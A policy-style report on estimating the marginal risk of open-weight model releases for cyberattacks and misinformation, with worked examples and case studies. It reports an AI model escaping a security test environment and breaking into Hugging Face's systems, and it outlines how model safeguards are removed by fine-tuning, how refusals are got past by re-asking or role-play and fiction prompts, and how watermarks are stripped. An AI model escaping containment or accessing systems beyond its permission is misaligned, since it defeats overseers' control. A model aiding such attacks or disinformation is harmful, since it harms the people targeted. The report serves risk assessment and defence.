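Attackers can download the same weights as the researchers who look for faults in them, so anyone judging a release also needs an estimate of how much harm it will add. This marginal risk leaves out the damage that they would have done anyway with existing tools and models. For one kind of misuse, such as breaking into computer systems, the marginal risk over a year is

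(sum over types of attacker of N × Δp × D) − B

N is the number of attackers of one type. Δp is the rise in each attacker's chance of success once the model is public, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. B is the harm that defenders prevent with the same model and could not have prevented without it. N includes people who make their first attempt because of the model, and their chance of success before the release is counted as zero.

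The sum adds up misuse by type of attacker because a model can greatly expand what a novice can do but add almost nothing for a state agency with trained staff. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes sorting attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can keep trying. Zhang finds that developers routinely don't state their assumptions about attackers, which makes their test results hard to compare.

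### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer is about to publish a model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer networks.

| Type of attacker | Number | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | $20,000 | $0.4 million |
| Criminal groups | 200 | 20% | 23% | $1 million | $6.0 million |
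| State-backed teams | 10 | 60% | 61% | $50 million | $5.0 million |
| All attackers | | | | | $11.4 million |

Suppose 1,000 organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and each avoids an average loss of $5,000 a year. B is then $5 million and the marginal risk is $6.4 million. If 3,000 organisations did this, B would be $15 million and the release would reduce total harm by $3.6 million.

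The annual damage these attackers cause rises from $342 million before the release to $353.4 million after it, an increase of $11.4 million. Blaming the model for all the damage would overstate its effect on these attackers by a factor of about 31.

The result also depends on which models are already public. If an earlier open model had given attackers nine tenths of the same advantage, the new one would add only $1.14 million of harm. But defenders would have had the earlier model too, and if it had given them nine tenths of their benefit, B would fall to $0.5 million and the marginal risk would be $0.64 million. Discounting the harm but not the benefit would be a mistake.

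The formula is less useful for rare catastrophes. If ten groups each want to start an epidemic that would cause $1 trillion of damage, a model that raises each group's chance of success by one in ten thousand adds $1 billion of expected harm, while one that raises it by one in a million adds $10 million. No test can distinguish these two cases, so developers who worry about biological weapons usually set a limit on a model's capabilities and test whether the model exceeds it.

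### Where the idea comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned marginal risk into a framework for judging open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the framework's six steps. The analyst first specifies the threat, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then sets out the evidence that publishing weights adds to the risk, how hard the added risk is to defend against, and the uncertainties and assumptions behind the result.

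When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk. They also found that researchers sometimes disagreed because they had studied different steps under different assumptions. For example, a researcher might have shown that a model gives dangerous answers without checking whether a search engine gives them too.

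The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same idea in a July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Zhang cites the NTIA among official bodies that recognise withholding the weights of the most capable models as one of the strongest safeguards, but says there is still no clear mechanism for deciding when to withhold them.

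Both documents predate most of the evidence now available. The evidence is much better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because governments have since tested many models on hacking and seen criminals use them.

### Assume that attackers remove the safeguards

Estimates of an attacker's chance of success after release should assume that the attacker's copy of the model no longer refuses harmful requests. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that all of them could be modified to bypass their safeguards.

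This assumption applies to novices as well as experts. A novice who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model can still download a copy that someone else has altered, and people have published many such "uncensored" versions. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one person's modification can reach many users. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the GLM family of open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in open release.

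Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This is a reason to estimate N separately for each type of attacker, but a weaker reason to leave novices out, because commercial hosts rent out many large open models by the hour or by the word.

Some attackers will not need to alter the model. When government testers gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, it occasionally refused, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times. A refusal rate on the developer's own tests is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker can get from a model, and it describes only the unaltered model.

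### Measure what the model can do at worst

After excluding safeguards, the analyst needs to know how capable an attacker could make the model. OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss is still one of the most detailed public examples of how to assess this. OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger of the two models to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

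In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could train a finished open-weight model further but could not build one from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few real attackers could match.

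First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and its scores on general science questions held up. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it reasoned, to answer expert questions, and to find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text.

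In biology, the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of OpenAI's four tests and one point better on the fourth. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. On four other tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, the two models scored about the same on average. Gpt-oss did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

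The altered model generally scored highest among the open models in biology, but often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on one set of procedures, and clearly ahead of all three open rivals on a new troubleshooting test. On SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek R1 by three to five points. Wallace and colleagues found that, on most tests without web access, at least one open model already scored as well or nearly as well as the version that OpenAI intended to publish.

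Cybersecurity training made little difference. The altered model's gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat it on every test. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles.

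The team concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to biological risk but would not advance the frontier significantly, and OpenAI released the model. The team did not give the open rivals the extra training or the same tools that gpt-oss received. The rivals' scores therefore understated their worst-case abilities, and gpt-oss's true lead over them was probably smaller than the measured one. This error makes the release look more dangerous than it was, so it does not undermine OpenAI's decision.

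Other limits weaken the case for the decision. The team had little specialised training data, used simple tools, and did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text, so a better-equipped attacker might have got further. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, although METR reviewed its methods. Most importantly, the tests measured scores rather than Δp, and nobody knows how many extra points on a troubleshooting test amount to one more successful attack.

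The cybersecurity result is also out of date. Wallace and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that every model they had evaluated was well below the High level in that field. By April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that British government testers had seen. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have since solved the hardest simulated network those testers had built.

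Clear negative results are becoming rarer. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can still watch for such use because Opus 4.6 is a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model with the same uncertain result could not.

A regulator reading a developer's worst-case test should check that the testers removed the model's refusals, trained it further in the dangerous field and gave it the tools an attacker would use. The regulator should also check whether the testers did the same to rival models. If they didn't, the test shows how capable an attacker could make this model but gives a distorted estimate of how much misuse the release adds.

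### Set the baseline

An attacker's chance of success before a release depends on what they can already use. For cyberattacks, the best public estimate comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

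AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

The second kind was a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks and because a model may get stuck either by failing to hack the next computer or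 by losing track of a long plan. The networks also had no staff or software defending them.

Other work gives a similar range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data and estimated the general gap at four to eight months. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, cited an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open model released within about two months of two leading closed models. Kimi 2.5 was competitive with them on structured security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting new weaknesses.

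A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability, because models do not improve at a steady rate. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 helped with the attacks without refusing. Any baseline needs a date, because developers have since released more open models, including GLM-5.3.

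A new model that is weaker than an open model anyone can already download adds almost no marginal risk, unless it is much cheaper or easier to run. Most small models that a hospital might fine-tune and share fall into this group. If the new model is the strongest open model yet, its developer should compare it first with the previous strongest, and then with what attackers can get from closed models.

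The baseline should include closed models only to the extent that attackers can use them. A criminal may be able to jailbreak a closed model, or split a harmful job into requests that each look innocent, but the provider may notice and close the account. An attacker who relies on a closed model is therefore less likely to succeed than the model's test scores suggest, so an open model of equal ability would still add some risk of misuse.

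The baseline also changes after the release. If a rival would have published an equally capable model three months later, the first developer's release adds only three months of harm. In the invented example, a marginal risk of $6.4 million a year would shrink to $1.6 million in total. But a developer that wants to publish has an incentive to believe that a rival is close behind, so a regulator should ask for evidence, such as a rival's announced release date.

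AISI values the lag because it gives software companies with access to the best closed models time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. A release that shortened the lag from seven months to four would give them three fewer months. The model's own scores do not reflect this lost time, but it belongs in Δp because more targets would still be open to attack when the model came out.

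### Compare the estimate with events

Until the autumn of 2026, the evidence about AI and cyberattacks came mostly from tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected a sharp rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit weaknesses at a rate that matched the surge in discoveries, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 3 November 2026).

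Ten days later, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued an alert about ARTEX, a program that lets a language model break into computer systems with little human help. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reported that criminals had used it since at least August against banks, governments, health care and other sectors. Some gained administrator access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In another, they broke into a backup service through which they could reach more than 2,250 of its customers.

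ARTEX has no language model of its own, so users connect it to one. The FBI lists Claude and GPT among the options, along with DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family, were the most common on the attackers' computers that investigators examined. The FBI attributes their popularity to their balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the job as authorised security testing.

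This is the most specific public evidence that attackers prefer models with published weights, but it does not show that publishing the weights helped them. DeepSeek also sells access to models on its own servers, where safeguards are weak but the company could in principle cut an attacker off. Only attackers who ran a downloaded copy, or rented one from another host, depended on the release of the weights.

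In a 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the centre named ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention and attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on someone else's servers. The NCSC did not say how much of the rise came from open models and how much from resellers. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some of the attacks interrupted services and others gave intruders access they could use later.

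The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), where "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The FBI warned that such campaigns had hit critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, including government and law enforcement. The document's technical section describes how the attacks look to the victim and gives no breakdown between open and closed models. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. These attacks, covered in a statement that week, hit federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

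Together these warnings show that criminals use AI in real attacks and that models with published weights are among their usual tools. They do not measure marginal risk. If every open model vanished, some attackers would give up and others would buy from a reseller. A release adds only the first group, and no agency has published an estimate of its size.

The NCSC reported that AI agents gave the attackers speed, scale, persistence and lower costs. It also reported that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools their agents used gave the typical attacker no new capability. A cheap model might therefore add to misuse mainly by letting attackers try more often.

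One long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $850, an attacker could make ten runs with Opus or 714 with V4-Pro. If each run had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success (another invented number), the chance of at least one success would be 1% after ten runs and 51% after 714.

Real attacks would not follow this calculation closely. V4-Pro made less progress than Opus in each run, and runs that fail for the same reason are not independent. Wallace and colleagues also note that an attacker may be able to make hundreds of attempts against a copy of a program on their own machine, but would probably be reluctant to make that many on a live system if they wanted to stay unnoticed. AISI based its comparison on the developers' advertised prices for hosted use, so the saving did not depend on downloading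 the model. Publication may still keep prices low, because several hosts can compete to offer the same model.

ARTEX shows how hard it is to withdraw a release. Its developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but the FBI found that copies, modified versions and a commercial edition kept it available. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that states as well as criminals use ARTEX. The attackers' advantage came from combining ARTEX with a model, so an estimate for a new model should assume that attackers will connect it to the best such program, even if the model's developer tested it with a simpler one.

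### Count what defenders gain

The best-documented case of an open model helping defenders comes from the hosting company Hugging Face. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent ran code on one of the company's machines by uploading a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of computers over a weekend.

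The company's staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions to analyse. They first sent it to leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which meant that this second analysis sent none of the attack data, including the credentials in it, to an outside provider. GLM-5.2 helped them reconstruct the attack, identify the stolen credentials and tell real damage from decoys. The work took hours, when they would have expected it to take days.

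Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done so during a security test, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. The models had escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. The attacker was therefore an experimental model that the public could not use, and it was the defenders who used the open model.

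This is only one case, and the company that reported it makes its money from open models. Another AI system detected the intrusion, and staff closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines, so GLM-5.2's contribution to B is only the harm that its faster analysis prevented. That harm may have been substantial, since every stolen credential was usable until someone found and cancelled it, but nobody has quantified it.

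B should include only what defenders could not have done without open models. A closed provider could have offered the company a vetted account with looser safeguards. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who says that some providers give special access to defensive security researchers but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. If such accounts became easy to obtain before an emergency, open models would add less for defenders, though they would still let defenders keep the attack data on site. Hugging Face advises others to install and check a capable model in advance, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A hospital that holds patient records has the same reasons to have a model ready.

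Defenders in general may gain less from AI than attackers do. David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated defence would struggle to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But software developers have been repairing weaknesses at record rates. The head of the NCSC said that the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month, and credited AI with speeding up both discovery and repair. Those repairs count in favour of a particular open release only if developers used that model to make them and had no equally good alternative.

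### When small additions add up

Critics of marginal risk, including Bengio and colleagues, object that individually acceptable additions can accumulate. In the invented example, the first release raised the novices' chance of success by a fifth, from 1.0% to 1.2%. If nine more releases each raised it by another fifth, it would reach 1.0% × 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2%.

| Release | Successful novices per year, out of 10,000 | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the time before the first |
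|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | | |
| First | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 144 | 24 | 44 |
| Fifth | 249 | 41 | 149 |
| Tenth | 619 | 103 | 519 |

Each developer can truthfully say that its model raised the novices' chance of success by only a fifth. Yet six times as many novices succeed as before, and each developer is responsible for only a fraction of the rise. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI recommend looking at absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds, because successive open releases could reach a high or critical level of danger without any one of them adding enough risk to be stopped.

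A fixed baseline avoids the problem by comparing every model with the time before the first release. Defenders of marginal risk reply that this holds each developer responsible for misuse that other models already allow. The tenth developer would be held responsible for 519 extra successes, although withholding its model would prevent only 103, and even fewer if another company were about to publish something similar. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applies this argument to national policy in Hall's article, saying that once capable models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable ones from attackers elsewhere. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that an American withdrawal would leave Chinese models dominant, which he considers more dangerous, and urges the US to develop safer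 open models instead.

The reply is sound for a developer that follows others, but a developer releasing the strongest model yet published cannot say that other developers' models already allow the same misuse. The reply also holds only if nobody can influence the series as a whole. A company deciding about the tenth model controls only the last 103 successes, but a government, or several acting together, could have set a limit that covered all ten models.

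Suppose regulators decided in advance to accept no more than 300 successful novices a year. The sixth release would pass, bringing the total to 299, but the seventh would fail because it would bring the total to 358, even though it would add only about 60. In practice, regulators cannot count future successes, so they would have to express the limit as a level of ability in tests, as OpenAI does with its High level. Tse and colleagues argue that such limits should be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can still add safeguards after release.

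When deciding whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI compared the model both with a fixed level of danger and with the open models already available. The release would have been harder to defend with only one of these results. Someone judging a new model can make the same two comparisons and publish both figures. If the figures conflict because a more dangerous model is already public, withholding the new one will prevent little misuse, and more effort has to go into repairing the systems that attackers are likely to target.

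## How to judge the effect on misinformation

A false story does harm only if somebody reads it and believes it, so the number of stories a model can write is a poor measure of the damage. Roughly, the number of people a campaign misleads is

(false texts × average readers per text × share of readers convinced) − readers whom corrections win back

Language models mainly increase the number of false items published. Suppose a campaigner uses one to add 500 invented accounts of vaccine injuries to a website. If each account gets two readers and one reader in ten believes it, the 500 accounts mislead 100 people. At the same rate, a single account that a popular influencer shares with 150,000 readers would mislead 15,000.

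Judging a particular release means following a falsehood from the writer to the reader and considering the marginal risk at each step.

| Step | What to ask | What publishing the weights changes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | What would the text have cost anyway? | Users pay no provider, but need a computer that can run the model |
| Getting past safeguards | Would a hosted model have refused? | Users can remove the refusals, and no provider filters the answers |
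| Tracing | Can anyone link the text to its source? | No provider keeps a record, and watermarks are easy to leave out |
| Spreading | Who passes it on, and to how many people? | Very little |
| Correcting | Who can stop the source or answer the claim? | No provider can close the account, but outsiders can build better detection tools |

### GPT-2 and the fear of cheap fake news

The first big argument about publishing a language model was about how much easier it would make producing text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abusive posts on social media. It therefore published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights.

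Larger versions followed in May (355 million weights), August (774 million) and November (1.5 billion). In August OpenAI (2019) planned to release the largest version within a few months, but said that misuse or a research partner's findings might change that plan.

Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last increase was only 0.19 points, which OpenAI gave as a reason for releasing the largest version. This was an early example of judging a release by what it adds to the models already available. Another partner, a centre for the study of extremism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists.

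By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse". MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also released a model in stages, applauded the gradual approach but doubted that the fanfare was justified. The delay also gave less protection than it seemed to, because several outsiders reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019, according to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

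GPT-2's record is weak evidence about today's models, although it is often remembered as a false alarm. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, and generated text has since improved in both respects. The company also could not monitor how people used downloaded copies, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

### Why labels and watermarks come off

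If a provider could mark everything its model writes, platforms and readers could at least recognise machine-written text. One option is a watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the choice of words. The model supplies probabilities for the next word, and a separate program picks the word. In a common design, this program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves at every step and slightly favours one of them.

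Readers don't notice the favoured words, but anyone with the key can count them. A 200-word text written by a human would contain about 100, give or take 7. A text with 140 exceeds that average by nearly six times the usual variation, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts.

The program that picks the words is separate from the weights, so someone who downloads a model can run their own program and leave the watermark out. A developer can try to train the watermark into the weights, so that the model is more likely to produce certain words. But Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove such a watermark by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how their program picks words. A hosted service can also attach tags and signed records of origin to every image and video, but a person who runs the model at home decides whether to add them.

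Watermarks on hosted models are not secure either, since a campaigner can reword the text by hand or with a second, downloaded model. People who want to hide a text's origin already make cruder edits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operator who had ChatGPT write articles for African news sites. One article was published without its long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, and its sentences no longer made sense.

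Providers have a better way to trace text because they can search their own records. OpenAI matched six posts by six accounts on X to a single ChatGPT request. If the campaigner had run a model on their own computer, nobody else could have made this match, because only the campaigner would have had a record of the request.

### A network that ran its own models

Despite this, investigators have traced one large campaign, CopyCop, to downloaded models. CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news websites that mostly pose as local newspapers in countries such as the United States and France. The security company Recorded Future counted more than 300 new sites in 2025 up to September. Its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence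 service.

Recorded Future also judges it very likely that the network writes its articles with "uncensored" models on its own servers. Some articles still contained the model's remarks to its operator. One remark gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff of a small Llama 3 model. In a French television interview, Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles for fine-tuning models.

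The US Treasury had already found part of this arrangement in December 2024, when it concluded that the GRU paid a Moscow think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news sites (cited in YAC News, *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates*, 2026). The exact model is less certain, but Recorded Future names two popular altered versions of Llama 3, each with about 8 billion weights, as likely candidates.

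Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's operators struggled to get these models to produce text in the format their websites needed. One supposed exclusive about a Russian attack ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Dougan complained that there were no very good models for spreading Russian news.

The network gained independence, since no company could read its requests or close its account. It probably gained less in ability, because much of the work was rewriting ordinary news articles with a slant, and other campaigns have used ChatGPT for similar work.

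A campaign may go ahead even if a hosted model refuses to help. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. In other reports, the user claimed that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nobody has shown which model, if any, wrote the posts about Takaichi.

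### Campaigns that used ChatGPT

Most of the campaigns in OpenAI's threat reports used ChatGPT for routine writing. Besides the articles for African news sites, the company's February 2026 report covers a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. It also covers a set of accounts that wrote posts for Rybar, a Russian propaganda network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers.

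In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese campaigns. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and the other attacked American tariffs. OpenAI noted the irony of the operators using an American model for this, and did not know why they had done so when Chinese security services were supposed to favour open-weight models on local machines.

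Other campaigns needed AI for only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts advertising its website. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. In October the company reported on a Russian front organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the organisation published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Taking the model away from such a campaign would have removed only a small part of it.

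### How many people the campaigns reached

OpenAI and Recorded Future both rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. The scale runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 covers activity that stays on one platform and does not spread, category 3 covers campaigns that reach several communities on several platforms, and category 4 covers those that break into mainstream media.

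| Campaign | Model | Known audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop, 2025 | Llama 3 on its own servers (very likely) | High engagement for selected stories | Usually 3 or 4 |
| Against Takaichi, 2025 | Unknown, after ChatGPT refused | At most 4 views per YouTube video and 108 per image on Pixiv | Not rated |
| Alleged cult leader, Argentina | ChatGPT | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
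| Articles for African news sites | ChatGPT | About 3,000 followers for its largest Facebook page; articles on several news sites | Low 4 |
| Posts for the Rybar network | ChatGPT | From 57 to more than 150,000 views per post | High 3 |
| Data centres and tariffs, 2026 | ChatGPT | Little or none | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | ChatGPT | 10,000 to 20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel | Low 3 |

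CopyCop has the highest ratings in the table, but its open models probably don't explain those ratings. The stories that spread were mostly deepfakes, forged documents and interviews with invented whistleblowers, which pro-Russian influencers then promoted. The rewritten news articles served mainly to make the websites look real. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media, while the rest just republished rewritten news. A year earlier, Recorded Future (2024) found that the network's new AI-written content got little or no amplification.

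France's agency for countering foreign interference describes a similar route for the fabrications. According to YAC News, the agency counted 77 operations by a Russian group called Storm-1516 between August 2023 and March 2025. Recorded Future treats Storm-1516 as another name for CopyCop, although others track the two separately. A throwaway account or a paid stranger first posted the fake, then websites posing as news outlets repeated it, and finally Russian state media and embassies passed it on. A language model can write content for the websites, but it can't provide the people who first post the fake or those at the state media and embassies who pass it on.

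OpenAI traced six posts for the Rybar network to one request to the same model, so they come close to an experiment on what determines a post's reach. The most popular had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

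The table is a poor basis for comparing open and closed models. OpenAI rated the campaigns on its own service, and it has an interest in showing that it stops misuse early. It also sees only people who use its products, whereas investigators find campaigns that use downloaded models mostly when the operators make mistakes, so a careful campaign that runs its own model may never be listed. The scale measures how far a story spreads, and none of these reports measured how many readers believed what they read.

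Most ways to stop a misinformation campaign work the same way whichever model it uses. Social media platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts in the campaign against Takaichi within days, by the operators' own count, and Meta took down the fake African news pages. Recorded Future recommends that governments and journalists keep exposing such networks, and considers fact-checks and notes by other users effective at balancing what people find in search results. Publishing a model's weights removes one measure, because a company cannot ban someone from a model they have downloaded. The Takaichi campaign suggests that a ban may not stop a well-staffed group, though it could matter more for a lone campaigner with no alternative.

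### Deliberate falsehoods about health

A chatbot that gives false medical answers to someone asking for advice reaches a smaller audience but poses a more direct danger. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily someone could build such a chatbot on purpose. Such deliberate misuse differs from a model accepting a false statement in a clinical note, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

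The team accessed five models through their programming interfaces and instructed each to answer health questions incorrectly and in a formal, scientific tone. They put this in the system instruction, a standing instruction that a chatbot's operator writes and its users normally never see. They then asked each model ten questions, twice each. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information* lists the questions, which include whether sunscreen causes skin cancer, whether vaccines are safe and whether garlic works better than antibiotics.

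GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok Beta and Llama 3.2-90B Vision each gave false answers 20 times out of 20, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times out of 20. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, some of it with invented references. Llama, the only open-weight model, gave false answers as often as three of the closed ones. The researchers had not altered any model, so a campaigner could have got this result without removing Llama's safeguards.

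Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) tested finished products in a later audit, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*. In November 2025, they sent each of six chat services 90 prompts covering six false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. Thirty prompts asked for disinformation directly, thirty asked the model to play a character, and thirty presented the request as fiction. The team counted an answer as disinformation only if it stated the false claim as fact, without a correction or warning.

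| Service and model | Direct requests | Playing a character | Fiction | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
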